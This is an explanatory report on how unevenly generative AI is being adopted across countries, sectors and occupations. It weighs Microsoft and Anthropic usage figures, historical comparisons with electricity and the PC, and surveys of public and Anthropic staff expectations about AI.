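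The averages hide large differences between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, generative AI use was 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *Microsoft reports that generative AI use keeps rising worldwide* (2026). The United States, where companies built most of the leading models, ranked only 21st, at 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 73.3%, a figure that also appears in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *The Emirates lead the world in generative AI use* (2026). ifeng gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which is the figure in Microsoft's report for the previous quarter, so the site probably failed to update it.

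Anthropic publishes a different measure, a usage index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population in the countries where Claude is available. A score of 2 means that a country's share of use is twice its share of that population. In August 2025 Israel scored about 7, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Countries with 1% higher income per head used Claude about 0.7% more per head. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use it about 60% more per head.

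The index counts conversations, so a programmer who uses Claude all day adds more to it than several people who each ask for a recipe. It therefore comes closer than Microsoft's count of users to measuring how intensively people use AI, though it covers only one company's product.

Claude use became more even across American states between August and November 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that, at this pace, use per person would be about equal across the country within two to five years. In March it lengthened the estimate to five to nine years. Anthropic found no similar narrowing among countries, and its March report suggested that use had become slightly more concentrated in the leading ones.

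The forecast for the states could easily be wrong. Each version of the index uses a sample of conversations from about a week, and in a small state such as Wyoming a few enthusiasts can raise the score in one sample and be absent from the next. The state's score then falls back towards the average even though underlying usage has not really changed, and this can look like convergence in a statistical model. The forecast also extends a three-month trend over several years, which is risky. Even if the states do converge, that would be weak evidence about whether Nigeria will catch up with Singapore, because the states share a language, a currency and many large employers.

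### What the logs miss

Microsoft bases its estimates on data from devices that run its software, then adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Because its software runs on few phones, the estimates must depend heavily on these adjustments in countries where most people go online only by phone.

Microsoft's estimates also look wrong for some rich countries. Microsoft estimated that 31.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in early 2026, well below its figure of 47.8% for France. Bick and colleagues' survey found instead that American workers were more likely than French workers to use AI, with 43% of American workers using it for their jobs. About 72% of working-age Americans have a job, so these workers alone would make up about 31% of the working-age population. Microsoft's figure could then include almost no students or people who use AI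 only at home. The survey is probably the better guide because it used the same questions in both countries. The gap between North and South is probably too large to be only an error, but small changes in it from one quarter to the next may not mean much.

Neither company's data measures AI use in China well. Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so its index leaves the country out. Microsoft includes China and estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a free chatbot, has 89% of the market there. That estimate is hard to reconcile with figures from the Chinese data firm QuestMobile, which ranked Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, ahead of DeepSeek in monthly users by late 2025. Microsoft may be missing many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. Because China has more than a billion people, an error there could noticeably change the world average, and the South's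 average too if Microsoft places China in that group.

### Why countries differ

Many people can't yet use AI because they lack electricity or internet access. In figures that Microsoft compiled, 98.1% of people in the North have electricity and 90.1% use the internet, compared with 88.9% and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026. This adjustment reduces the North's rate of AI use from 1.8 times the South's to 1.3 times, which suggests that internet access accounts for roughly half of the gap. The estimate is rough because Microsoft already uses internet access to estimate AI use, and because countries with poor access also tend to have lower incomes and less schooling.

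A connection may also be slow or unreliable. Undersea cables carry over 99% of data traffic between countries, and damage to them is a common cause of internet shutdowns, to which WIPO finds Africa particularly vulnerable. In 2023 only 12% of Africans had access to 5G, compared with 74% of Europeans. A text chatbot can run on a much slower connection than 5G, but a company can't easily move its customer service to AI if the internet fails every few weeks.

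Skills and language also limit who can use AI. Basic digital skills are more common in the North (70.1%) than in the South (48.2%). Countries where most people speak a language with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after Microsoft adjusts for income and internet access. AI models learn mainly from text, so they usually work worse in these languages.

The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft credits three causes. Models got better at Korean, with GPT-3.5 scoring 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100 on a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam. In April 2025, many Koreans started using ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The government was also promoting AI in schools and public services. National totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

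The mix of jobs in a country also affects how AI spreads there, as it does in the United States and Europe. In Anthropic's data for 2025, programming made up more than half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. India has a large software industry, so many of its early users were probably in the few jobs where AI was already most useful. Use in those jobs can grow quickly without affecting most of the workforce.

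Price is a bigger obstacle to using AI in poor countries than in rich ones. Where the average income is $1,000 a year, a subscription of $20 a month would cost almost a quarter of it. Even people who could afford one may lack a credit card. Free chatbots avoid both problems, though they usually limit how much people can use the best models. Price could therefore affect how much people use AI more than whether they use it at all, because an occasional question is free while an agent that works all day can be expensive.

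People in some countries can't buy access to the leading American models, either because AI companies and the US government restrict it or because their own governments block foreign services. The market share of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reflects these restrictions. Microsoft estimates it at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, while DeepSeek has few users in North America and western Europe. Restrictions on American models therefore don't necessarily keep people from using AI, but may leave them with weaker models.

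Computing power is even more concentrated than AI use. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Ordinary use does not depend much on where the data centre is, because a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer and reaching a data centre abroad adds only a fraction of a second. The United States has far more AI computing power than Singapore but, on Microsoft's figures, about half Singapore's rate of AI use. Location matters more when a law requires medical or bank records to stay in the country, when the local currency falls and foreign computing becomes more expensive, or when a supplier has too little capacity and serves its home customers first.

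Government policy may explain some of the leaders' success. The Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and used AI early in public services. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Microsoft attributes this to a deliberate strategy, but it has some reason to praise the country's approach because it has invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. The Emirates are also small and rich, with many foreign professionals, which may also help explain their success.

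None of these conditions guarantees that AI will make a country more productive, because the World Bank also lists weak management and institutions as constraints. A Ghanaian trading company with fast internet and free AI may still be unable to enforce a contract with a new supplier or get a loan to reorganise its warehouse. Such obstacles could explain why earlier technologies reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays but were used less intensively there than in rich countries.

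### Can poorer countries skip stages?

Poorer countries can skip some of the steps that richer ones took. They may also have less old equipment to protect, as Japan did when its workshops went straight from hand power to electric motors. The usual modern example is mobile phones, which many people got without ever having a landline. In Kenya, the mobile money service M-Pesa also lets people make payments without going to a bank. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average country used landlines at 34% of the Western intensity and mobile phones at 48%, so skipping landlines narrowed the gap but left most of it in place.

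Genetically modified cotton spread faster in South Africa than in the United States, which adopted it first. It covered 80% of cotton land after five years in South Africa and about ten in the United States. WIPO attributes this partly to South Africa's quicker approval process. Growers could also plant the seed without reorganising much else on their farms.

AI could help people in poorer countries who have a phone but no expert nearby. A farmer could photograph a diseased maize plant and find out what is wrong without waiting weeks for an adviser. Someone who can't read could ask by voice. Each conversation might bring a larger benefit than in a rich country, where the farmer could call an agronomist. But AI can't supply the pesticide the farmer would need to buy or the road needed to get the crop to market.

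Some middle-income and poorer countries seem to be catching up, though the South as a whole shows no sign of it yet. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 32% in Mongolia, 31% in Laos and about 25% in Vietnam and Cambodia, compared with 20% in the North. Microsoft's figures for late 2025 put Jordan at 27.0%, almost level with Finland at 27.3%, although Finland is many times richer. Income may matter less for AI than it did for earlier technologies, or the estimate for one of the two countries may be badly wrong, since official surveys show unusually high AI use among Finnish firms.

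Open-weight models offer another way to skip a stage. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and adapt it without the developer's permission. DeepSeek released its main model this way. A university in Senegal could adapt such a model to Wolof, and a hospital could run it without sending patients' records abroad. A foreign company or government couldn't switch off a copy that was already running.

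But running a large model is expensive even when the model is free. DeepSeek's flagship of early 2025 had 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and needed hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Smaller models can run on a laptop or a good phone, but they are less capable. Most people and firms will therefore still rent computing power, although open weights let many suppliers compete to provide it.

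Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. This is probably due more to DeepSeek's free chatbot than to its open weights. People can use the chatbot without a credit card, and Chinese companies such as Huawei have promoted it through partnerships with telecom firms. That makes it easier for Africans to start using AI, but they still depend on a foreign supplier. Open weights would matter more if African companies and universities built their own services with them, and counts of chatbot users would probably not include much of that activity.

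## Whether the historical delays are a guide to AI

Electric motors took about forty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to wait for cheap power and new buildings. An office can start using AI without either, so AI might change work much sooner. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Others expect it to take only years, mainly because an AI system, unlike a motor, could do some of the work of fitting itself into a business.

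### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects can spread slowly even if AI itself improves quickly. Developers have to turn better models into products, people have to change how they work, and organisations and laws often have to change too. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in the laboratory does little to speed up the later ones.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. In earlier research they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a supplier of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening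 reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it identified in the tests were ones a doctor had already spotted.

The sepsis tool's faults give hospitals good reason to be careful, but hospitals were already using the tool when those faults became clear. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators put new limits on trading only after the technology had spread. Danger seems to slow a technology mainly where somebody can block it before it is used, as the Food and Drug Administration can with medical devices.

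AI also learns slowly where it can't practise freely. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so this process may have to be repeated in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

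Narayanan has kept his view despite rapid progress since 2025. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers that July, Narayanan (2026) argued that existing models could eventually do a wide range of valuable work, but that removing the obstacles might take a couple of decades and better models would not speed this up much. He made one exception, saying that AI's effects might stop resembling those of past technologies if AI began to improve itself without human researchers. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, again named human and organisational change as the main limit on speed.

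Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks the change could take a century. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), he calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and argues that society resists change more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions. He had just spent a few weeks away from work, when it would have been easy not to think about AI. But most people in the 1920s wouldn't have noticed that factories were giving each machine its own motor, so daily life is a poor guide to changes in production.

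### The case for years

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks people use slow diffusion as an excuse for things AI can't yet do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Patel argued in an interview with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that adopting an AI system is much easier than hiring a person. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument by comparing AI with skilled, enterprising immigrants, who find useful work soon after they arrive without anyone having to rebuild the economy around them. In his view, AI that was equally adaptable could do the same.

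If Byrnes is right, much of the complementary investment that delayed earlier technologies becomes unnecessary. An AI system that could do a claims handler's whole job could use the same telephone, old database and approval process as the person it replaced, so the insurer could reorganise later or not at all.

The comparison with immigrants also shows where delays would remain. Even a skilled foreign surgeon needs a licence before she can operate. A firm can absorb one newcomer more easily than ten thousand, because someone has to assign and check their work.

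If good AI is easy to adopt, as Patel argues, then low use in 2026 means that current AI isn't good enough yet. Some of Narayanan's own research supports this conclusion. His team measured the reliability and accuracy of agents separately, using models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

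Reliability matters because two agents that are each right 70% of the time can differ greatly in usefulness. An insurer could give all its hail claims to an agent that always handles hail damage correctly and always gets water leaks wrong. If the agent instead failed at random on 30% of claims of every kind, a person would have to check every one. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

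He counts reliability among the obstacles that companies will not solve in the lab. That seems too strong, because developers can work on reliability directly, and raising it from 85% to 95% would cut failures by two thirds. If unreliability is the main obstacle to using agents, adoption could speed up suddenly once they are reliable enough for firms to stop checking everything. The argument for a delay of decades is stronger where the obstacle is a law, a liability rule or a clinical trial.

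Amodei takes a middle position, that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and reached $9–10 billion in 2025, but he expected this rate to start levelling off during 2026 and said the company still had to do a lot of selling. His admission that customers take time is more informative than his claim of fast adoption, because he has an interest in making AI sound irresistible.

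### AI compared with the PC and the internet

Surveys show that people took up AI faster than they took up personal computers. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reused questions from the US government's monthly employment survey, which had asked about home computers from 1984 and the internet from 2001. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they had replaced those technologies with generative AI in the questions. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI. PCs had reached only about 20% three years after the first mass-market model, and internet adoption was also slower than AI's.

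AI's lead over the PC is less certain at work. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that 23% of workers had used AI for their job in the past week, and that AI was spreading at work about as fast as the PC had. The published version put the share at 27% and found that AI was spreading faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that these comparisons ignore cost and intensity of use. PCs were expensive, so households and firms that bought one probably meant to use it a lot, whereas somebody who asks a free chatbot one question also counts as an AI user. They think that by some measures AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC. They may be right, but they don't give the figures needed to show it, such as how many hours people spent on early PCs. A clearer problem with the comparisons is that AI spread over computers, phones and networks that people already had,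 so its speed is partly the result of those earlier technologies' slow progress.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues more broadly that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, noting that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call such comparisons misleading because a social network is of little use until your friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription from the start. Threads, a social media app, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT and then disappointed. They add that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after the first rush, and that it had only about 200 million users a year later. The slowdown didn't last, and if Microsoft's estimates are roughly right, about a billion working-age people were using some kind of generative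 AI by mid-2026.

Time savings allow a rough test of whether better AI leads people to rely on it more. In late 2024, 27% of American workers had used AI for work in the past week, and by their own estimates it saved 1.4% of all work hours. By the second quarter of 2026, those figures had risen to 39.2% and 2.2%. If AI users work average hours, the average user saved about 5.2% of their time in 2024 and 5.6% in 2026, a small increase given how greatly AI had improved in between. Later users may be less enthusiastic than early ones, which would lower the average, and workers can only guess at how much time they save. Still, such a small increase is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

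One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples suggests that people can adopt AI faster than the historical delays imply. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this figure as evidence that making a technology available doesn't mean people will use it. Use of these models then rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which decided automatically when to think, so users didn't have to learn anything or change a habit. A software company can sometimes remove an obstacle for hundreds of millions of people by changing a default setting, which no maker of electric motors could do.

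### Can AI install itself?

AI can partly install itself, but the imaginary insurer shows how the remaining work limits the time saved. Suppose that reorganising its claims process takes 24 months: 12 to connect the old database and test the new software, six to get the regulator to accept automatic payments, and six to retrain the handlers. AI agents cut the technical work from 12 months to one. If each stage has to wait for the one before, the project now takes 13 months, and agents that finished the technical work instantly would save only one more.

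A delay of 13 months instead of 24 would still be a big change. Factory owners in 1900 had no machine that could redesign the building. AI agents can already do some of the equivalent work, since employees who have never programmed now build their own software with them. If the rest of the economy were like this insurer, AI's delay would probably be shorter than electricity's, though not close to zero.

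Software development is the best place to see how far agents have got, because programmers adopted them early. Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. He estimates that writing and debugging was about a third of the job. If agents do that third ten times faster, the whole job takes 70% as long, and programmers finish about 1.4 times as much. He thinks the other two parts may be growing. His estimate is approximate, but it fits the large study of coding agents in which programmers wrote much more code without finishing significantly more work.

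AI companies also send people to install their products, much as Detroit Edison once did with electric motors. OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on systems that recommend how much pesticide to use.

Redesigning a business may be harder for agents than programming because nobody can tell at once whether the new design is good. Research poses a similar problem. Narayanan's team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that other researchers have addressed in an unpublished paper. Those researchers then judge the results. In the first results, which Kapoor and colleagues reported in November 2026, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with a clear test of success, where AI is improving very fast, and open-ended tasks.

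Such limits may not last. In his July talk, Narayanan said AI seemed nowhere close to making the kind of surprising connections behind famous scientific discoveries. Four months later, Alpöge used Claude to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. Proving a theorem is still a different kind of task from reorganisation, because a computer can check only the proof. But anyone who predicts in 2026 that agents will still need people for a particular kind of work in 2030 runs a considerable risk of being wrong.

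Other parts of installation depend more on permission than on ability. An agent could draft the insurer's letter to the regulator in a minute, but the regulator might still take six months to reply. A court that holds the insurer liable for wrongly refusing a claim will probably want a person to take responsibility for the process, even if the agent designed it better than a person would have.

### What a few past cases can show

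People who agree that history is a guide can still get very different dates from it. The American productivity surge of the 1990s began about 14 years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, but about 40 years after firms started buying mainframe computers in the 1950s. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a 14-year delay would end in 2036, and a 40-year delay, about as long as electricity's, would end in 2062. The count could also start much earlier than ChatGPT, since banks and retailers were using machine learning long before 2022.

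There are also very few cases, and economists did not choose them at random. They study electricity and computers because both turned out to matter and because the delays were puzzling. They seldom study technologies that people expected to transform the economy but that fell short, so the eventual benefits look more certain than they are. Technologies that brought benefits quickly get less attention from people interested in delay, so long delays may look more typical than they are.

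Adding more technologies to the list doesn't solve the problem of having few independent cases. Some economists count the waterwheel, lasers and mass production as general-purpose technologies, but David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", since history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. The technologies also depend on each other, since computers need electricity and AI needs both. Comin and Hobijn's finding that countries adopt newer technologies sooner gives some reason to expect AI to move faster than electricity did. But they measured how long countries took to start using a technology, and productivity can take much longer to respond.

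David and Wright did more than almost anyone to develop the comparison between electric motors and computers. In 1999 they thought it showed only that disappointment with computers was premature. It could not be used to predict whether or when productivity would surge, because that depended on decisions not yet made.

David and Wright thought the computer industry had weakened the link between computers and productivity by selling general-purpose PCs, which every business had to adapt to its own work. AI companies face a similar choice. A general chatbot can help almost anyone a little, but an insurer still has to work out how to use it. A system built for insurance claims could come with most of that work done, but would be no use to a hospital. How quickly AI raises productivity may therefore depend partly on which kind of product is more profitable to sell.

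*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first but later depart from the course of earlier technologies. Slow effects in 2026 therefore don't settle whether the historical delays are a guide to AI, since they are consistent both with forty years of delay and with five years of delay followed by very rapid change.

Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI's effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted AI's abilities in 2026 remarkably well but was mostly wrong about its social effects. They use this to argue against confident predictions of upheaval, but it counts equally against confident predictions of slow change.

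Surveys of AI researchers are little help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues give this 69-year gap as an example of how much the wording of a question changes the answers, so it is weak evidence that diffusion will be slow. They also point out that somebody can expect extremely capable AI within a few years and still expect the economy to change slowly.

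### Different delays in different sectors

Both forecasts could be right about different parts of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful AI to have its effects "on different timescales in different sectors". The causes of past delays suggest that change should be quickest where the work is already digital, results are easy to check and few people have to agree, as in mathematics. Hospitals and builders will still face many of the delays that factories faced, however good AI becomes.

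New firms could widen the difference between sectors. Like the younger French cotton mills of 1806, a software company founded in 2026 has no old design to work around, so it can organise itself around agents from its first day. If it does well, customers can switch to it within months, so established software companies that change slowly can't hold back the industry for long. A new hospital needs a building, licences and hundreds of staff, so patients mostly have to wait for existing hospitals to change.

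In medicine, AI could change drug research as fast as mathematics while treatment changes at its old pace. AI might identify a promising drug in weeks, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, as Narayanan notes. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to find out whether computer simulations could replace some of this testing. That could shorten the wait considerably, but researchers would first have to show that the simulations predict what happens in patients, which also takes trials.

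Job numbers may be a poor guide to which sectors have changed fastest. Narayanan says machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed about the same, partly because cheaper translation leads people to translate more. A year earlier, he and Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Whichever account is right, translators' work changed long before there was any clear change in their numbers.

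Fast change in one sector can also make a slower sector work less well. AI makes it much easier to file a lawsuit, so law firms and their clients could bring far more cases within a year or two. Courts would have the same number of judges, so unless they changed how they work, people would wait longer for a verdict than before AI.

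## How uneven arrival affects the perception of risk

By late 2026 AI had changed how mathematicians and programmers work, but most people had seen little more of it than a chatbot. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, the Axios columnists VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If people judge AI by the effects they see around them, those who build it will probably expect far more from it than everyone else does.

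### What Anthropic's staff and other Americans expect

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees to mostly the same questions, asked in August 2026. (Korinek and colleagues used the same adults' answers in their economic model.) Both groups estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, ranging from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different views of what it would be able to do in 2030.

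| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they think AI could do by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

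The last row concerns the present and may explain why the forecasts differ. The groups agreed about what AI could do, but it had helped Anthropic's staff much more, and they had watched it improve at close range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes programmers who used to copy short pieces of code out of a chatbot and now hand agents hours of work. Someone who has seen that happen in three years may well expect as much change in the next four. A receptionist whose chatbot has become slightly better at writing emails has no such reason to expect large changes.

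In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. In a Korean summary of the study, Jeonghwan Park (2026) reports that the researchers think the two groups have experienced AI differently, and doubt that the groups hold different theories of the labour market.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Park notes that the American adults came from an opt-in online panel, so the sample left out anyone who is offline. Depending on the question, between 12 and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31 and 34%. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When the polling firm put the same questions to 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen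 to 44%. None of this is nearly enough to close a gap of about 50 percentage points.

### Other reasons for the gap

Experience is a plausible explanation, but people who already expected AI to change the world also had more reason to join Anthropic. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. People who dismissed that fear probably applied elsewhere, so staff may have had high expectations before they used an internal model.

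They also had money at stake. Anthropic went public three months after the survey, and its shares should be worth more if AI can soon do most office work. This matters even if everyone answered honestly, because it is easy to believe a forecast that would make you rich.

People's estimates of how much of their own work AI could do may differ largely because their occupations differ. Suppose everyone agreed that by 2030 AI could do 80% of a programmer's work and 20% of a nurse's. Programmers would then answer 80% and nurses 20%, despite agreeing about what AI could do. Differences in occupation can't explain the gap over Nobel-level discoveries this way, because that question isn't about the respondent's own job.

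Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people before and after they join an AI company, or by comparing Anthropic's programmers with programmers elsewhere who use the same tools. For now, the survey is about as consistent with people learning from experience as with believers and shareholders having high hopes.

Anthropic's shares can't fully explain the gap, because it extends beyond one company. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared AI experts with 5,410 American adults surveyed in August 2024 and found that the two groups differed widely in their enthusiasm and predictions.

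Experts don't always share the views common inside AI companies, though. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. The panel was too cautious about mathematics, but that is only weak evidence that it was too cautious about AI's effects on hospitals or building sites.

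### Where people worry most

People don't simply worry more about AI in countries where it has arrived. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more positive about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products make 62% of people in Britain nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and excite only 29%. Yet British workers used AI more than workers in the five other European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed.

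Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, found that about 35% of users in North America and 36% in western Europe had a negative or neutral view of AI, compared with 26% in Latin America and 24% in sub-Saharan Africa. Concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall view, and it was less common in the poorer regions. One explanation Anthropic suggests is that few people there use AI at work, so losing a job to it seems abstract.

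Low use of AI could explain optimism about it in Thailand, but hardly in Singapore. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Microsoft estimates that AI use is far higher in Singapore than in Thailand. The Emirates don't fit this explanation either, since they have the highest use of all and twice America's level of trust.

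Income doesn't explain everything, since Singapore and the Emirates are rich. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) links excitement about AI to how people see their country's economic prospects. Stanford HAI finds that Southeast Asians have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI. Someone who expects next year to be better, and who trusts the government to deal with any problems, has less reason to fear a new technology. These links are plausible, but with so few countries it is hard to separate the effects of prospects, trust and income.

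Ipsos also found that attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the release of ChatGPT, and changed little afterward. AI became much more capable and more widely used over the next three years. If people regularly updated their opinions of AI as it reached them, attitudes should have changed more.

### Users, young people and occupations

Worry about AI is widespread in the United States, and it extends to dangers that people can't have experienced yet. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in October 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

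People who use AI a lot worry less about job loss. In the first Public Record survey, of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Using AI doesn't seem to be what reduces the worry, because worry didn't fall as use spread. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily use at work rising from 15% to 23% of respondents between April and November 2025. The following March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative.

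The most likely reason for the difference is that enthusiasts adopted AI first. Among the 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home, nearly two thirds described themselves as early adopters of new technology, compared with 30% of the public. As people who were more reluctant start using AI, perhaps because their employers expect it, the average user should become more worried even if nobody changes their mind.

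Young people's views also count against the idea that using AI reassures people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that younger adults were deeply sceptical too. According to AInauten's summary of the survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 49% of all adults, and 48% of the younger group expected AI to harm society. They are also the group most likely to be looking for a first job, and the Stanford payroll data show that employment has fallen furthest behind among young people in exposed occupations. Their scepticism may therefore reflect worry about the job market more than worry about chatbots.

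Fear of job loss can also spread much faster than job loss itself. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions an August survey in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. This can be consistent with official statistics that show little effect on employment. If one person in 200 had lost a job to AI and everyone knew 60 people, chosen at random, about 26% would know at least one person who had. The respondents may also be wrong about why their friends lost their jobs.

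Berkowitz's main figures come from an October poll of more than 7,300 adults. Those who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points. Those who doubted it would create jobs outnumbered those who thought it would by 30.4 points. It is consistent to expect both growth and fewer jobs, and the more extreme scenarios from Korinek and colleagues combine the two.

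Some worries about AI depend more on occupation than others do. Among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, teachers were at least two and a half times as likely as average to have seen people's thinking skills decline, presumably their students', and nearly half of lawyers had come across unreliable answers from AI. Both groups were describing things that had happened at work. Worry about losing jobs was spread fairly evenly across occupations and was mostly about the future. Of the 18% of users who raised economic displacement, only about a quarter had seen it happen.

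AI can also affect people who never use it. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to their monthly energy bill. More people named electricity costs as their biggest concern (29%) than job loss (21%). A truck driver who lives next to a data centre may first feel the effects of AI through the electricity bill.

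### Risks that need many users and risks that need few

AI can destroy jobs on a large scale only if many firms use it for much of their work, and a society can't become dependent on AI that few people use. Both risks grow with adoption and intensity of use, so surveys and official statistics should give some warning of them. But AI use in one country can destroy jobs in another. A call centre in Manila, for example, may lose its contracts because its American clients have adopted AI.

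For now, people who fear dependence on AI mostly see it as a future problem. In the Public Record survey, 56% of Americans worried about dependence, but only about a fifth of those who worried would feel significant disruption if AI vanished tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't. People who aren't worried about dependence therefore seem to be more at risk of it.

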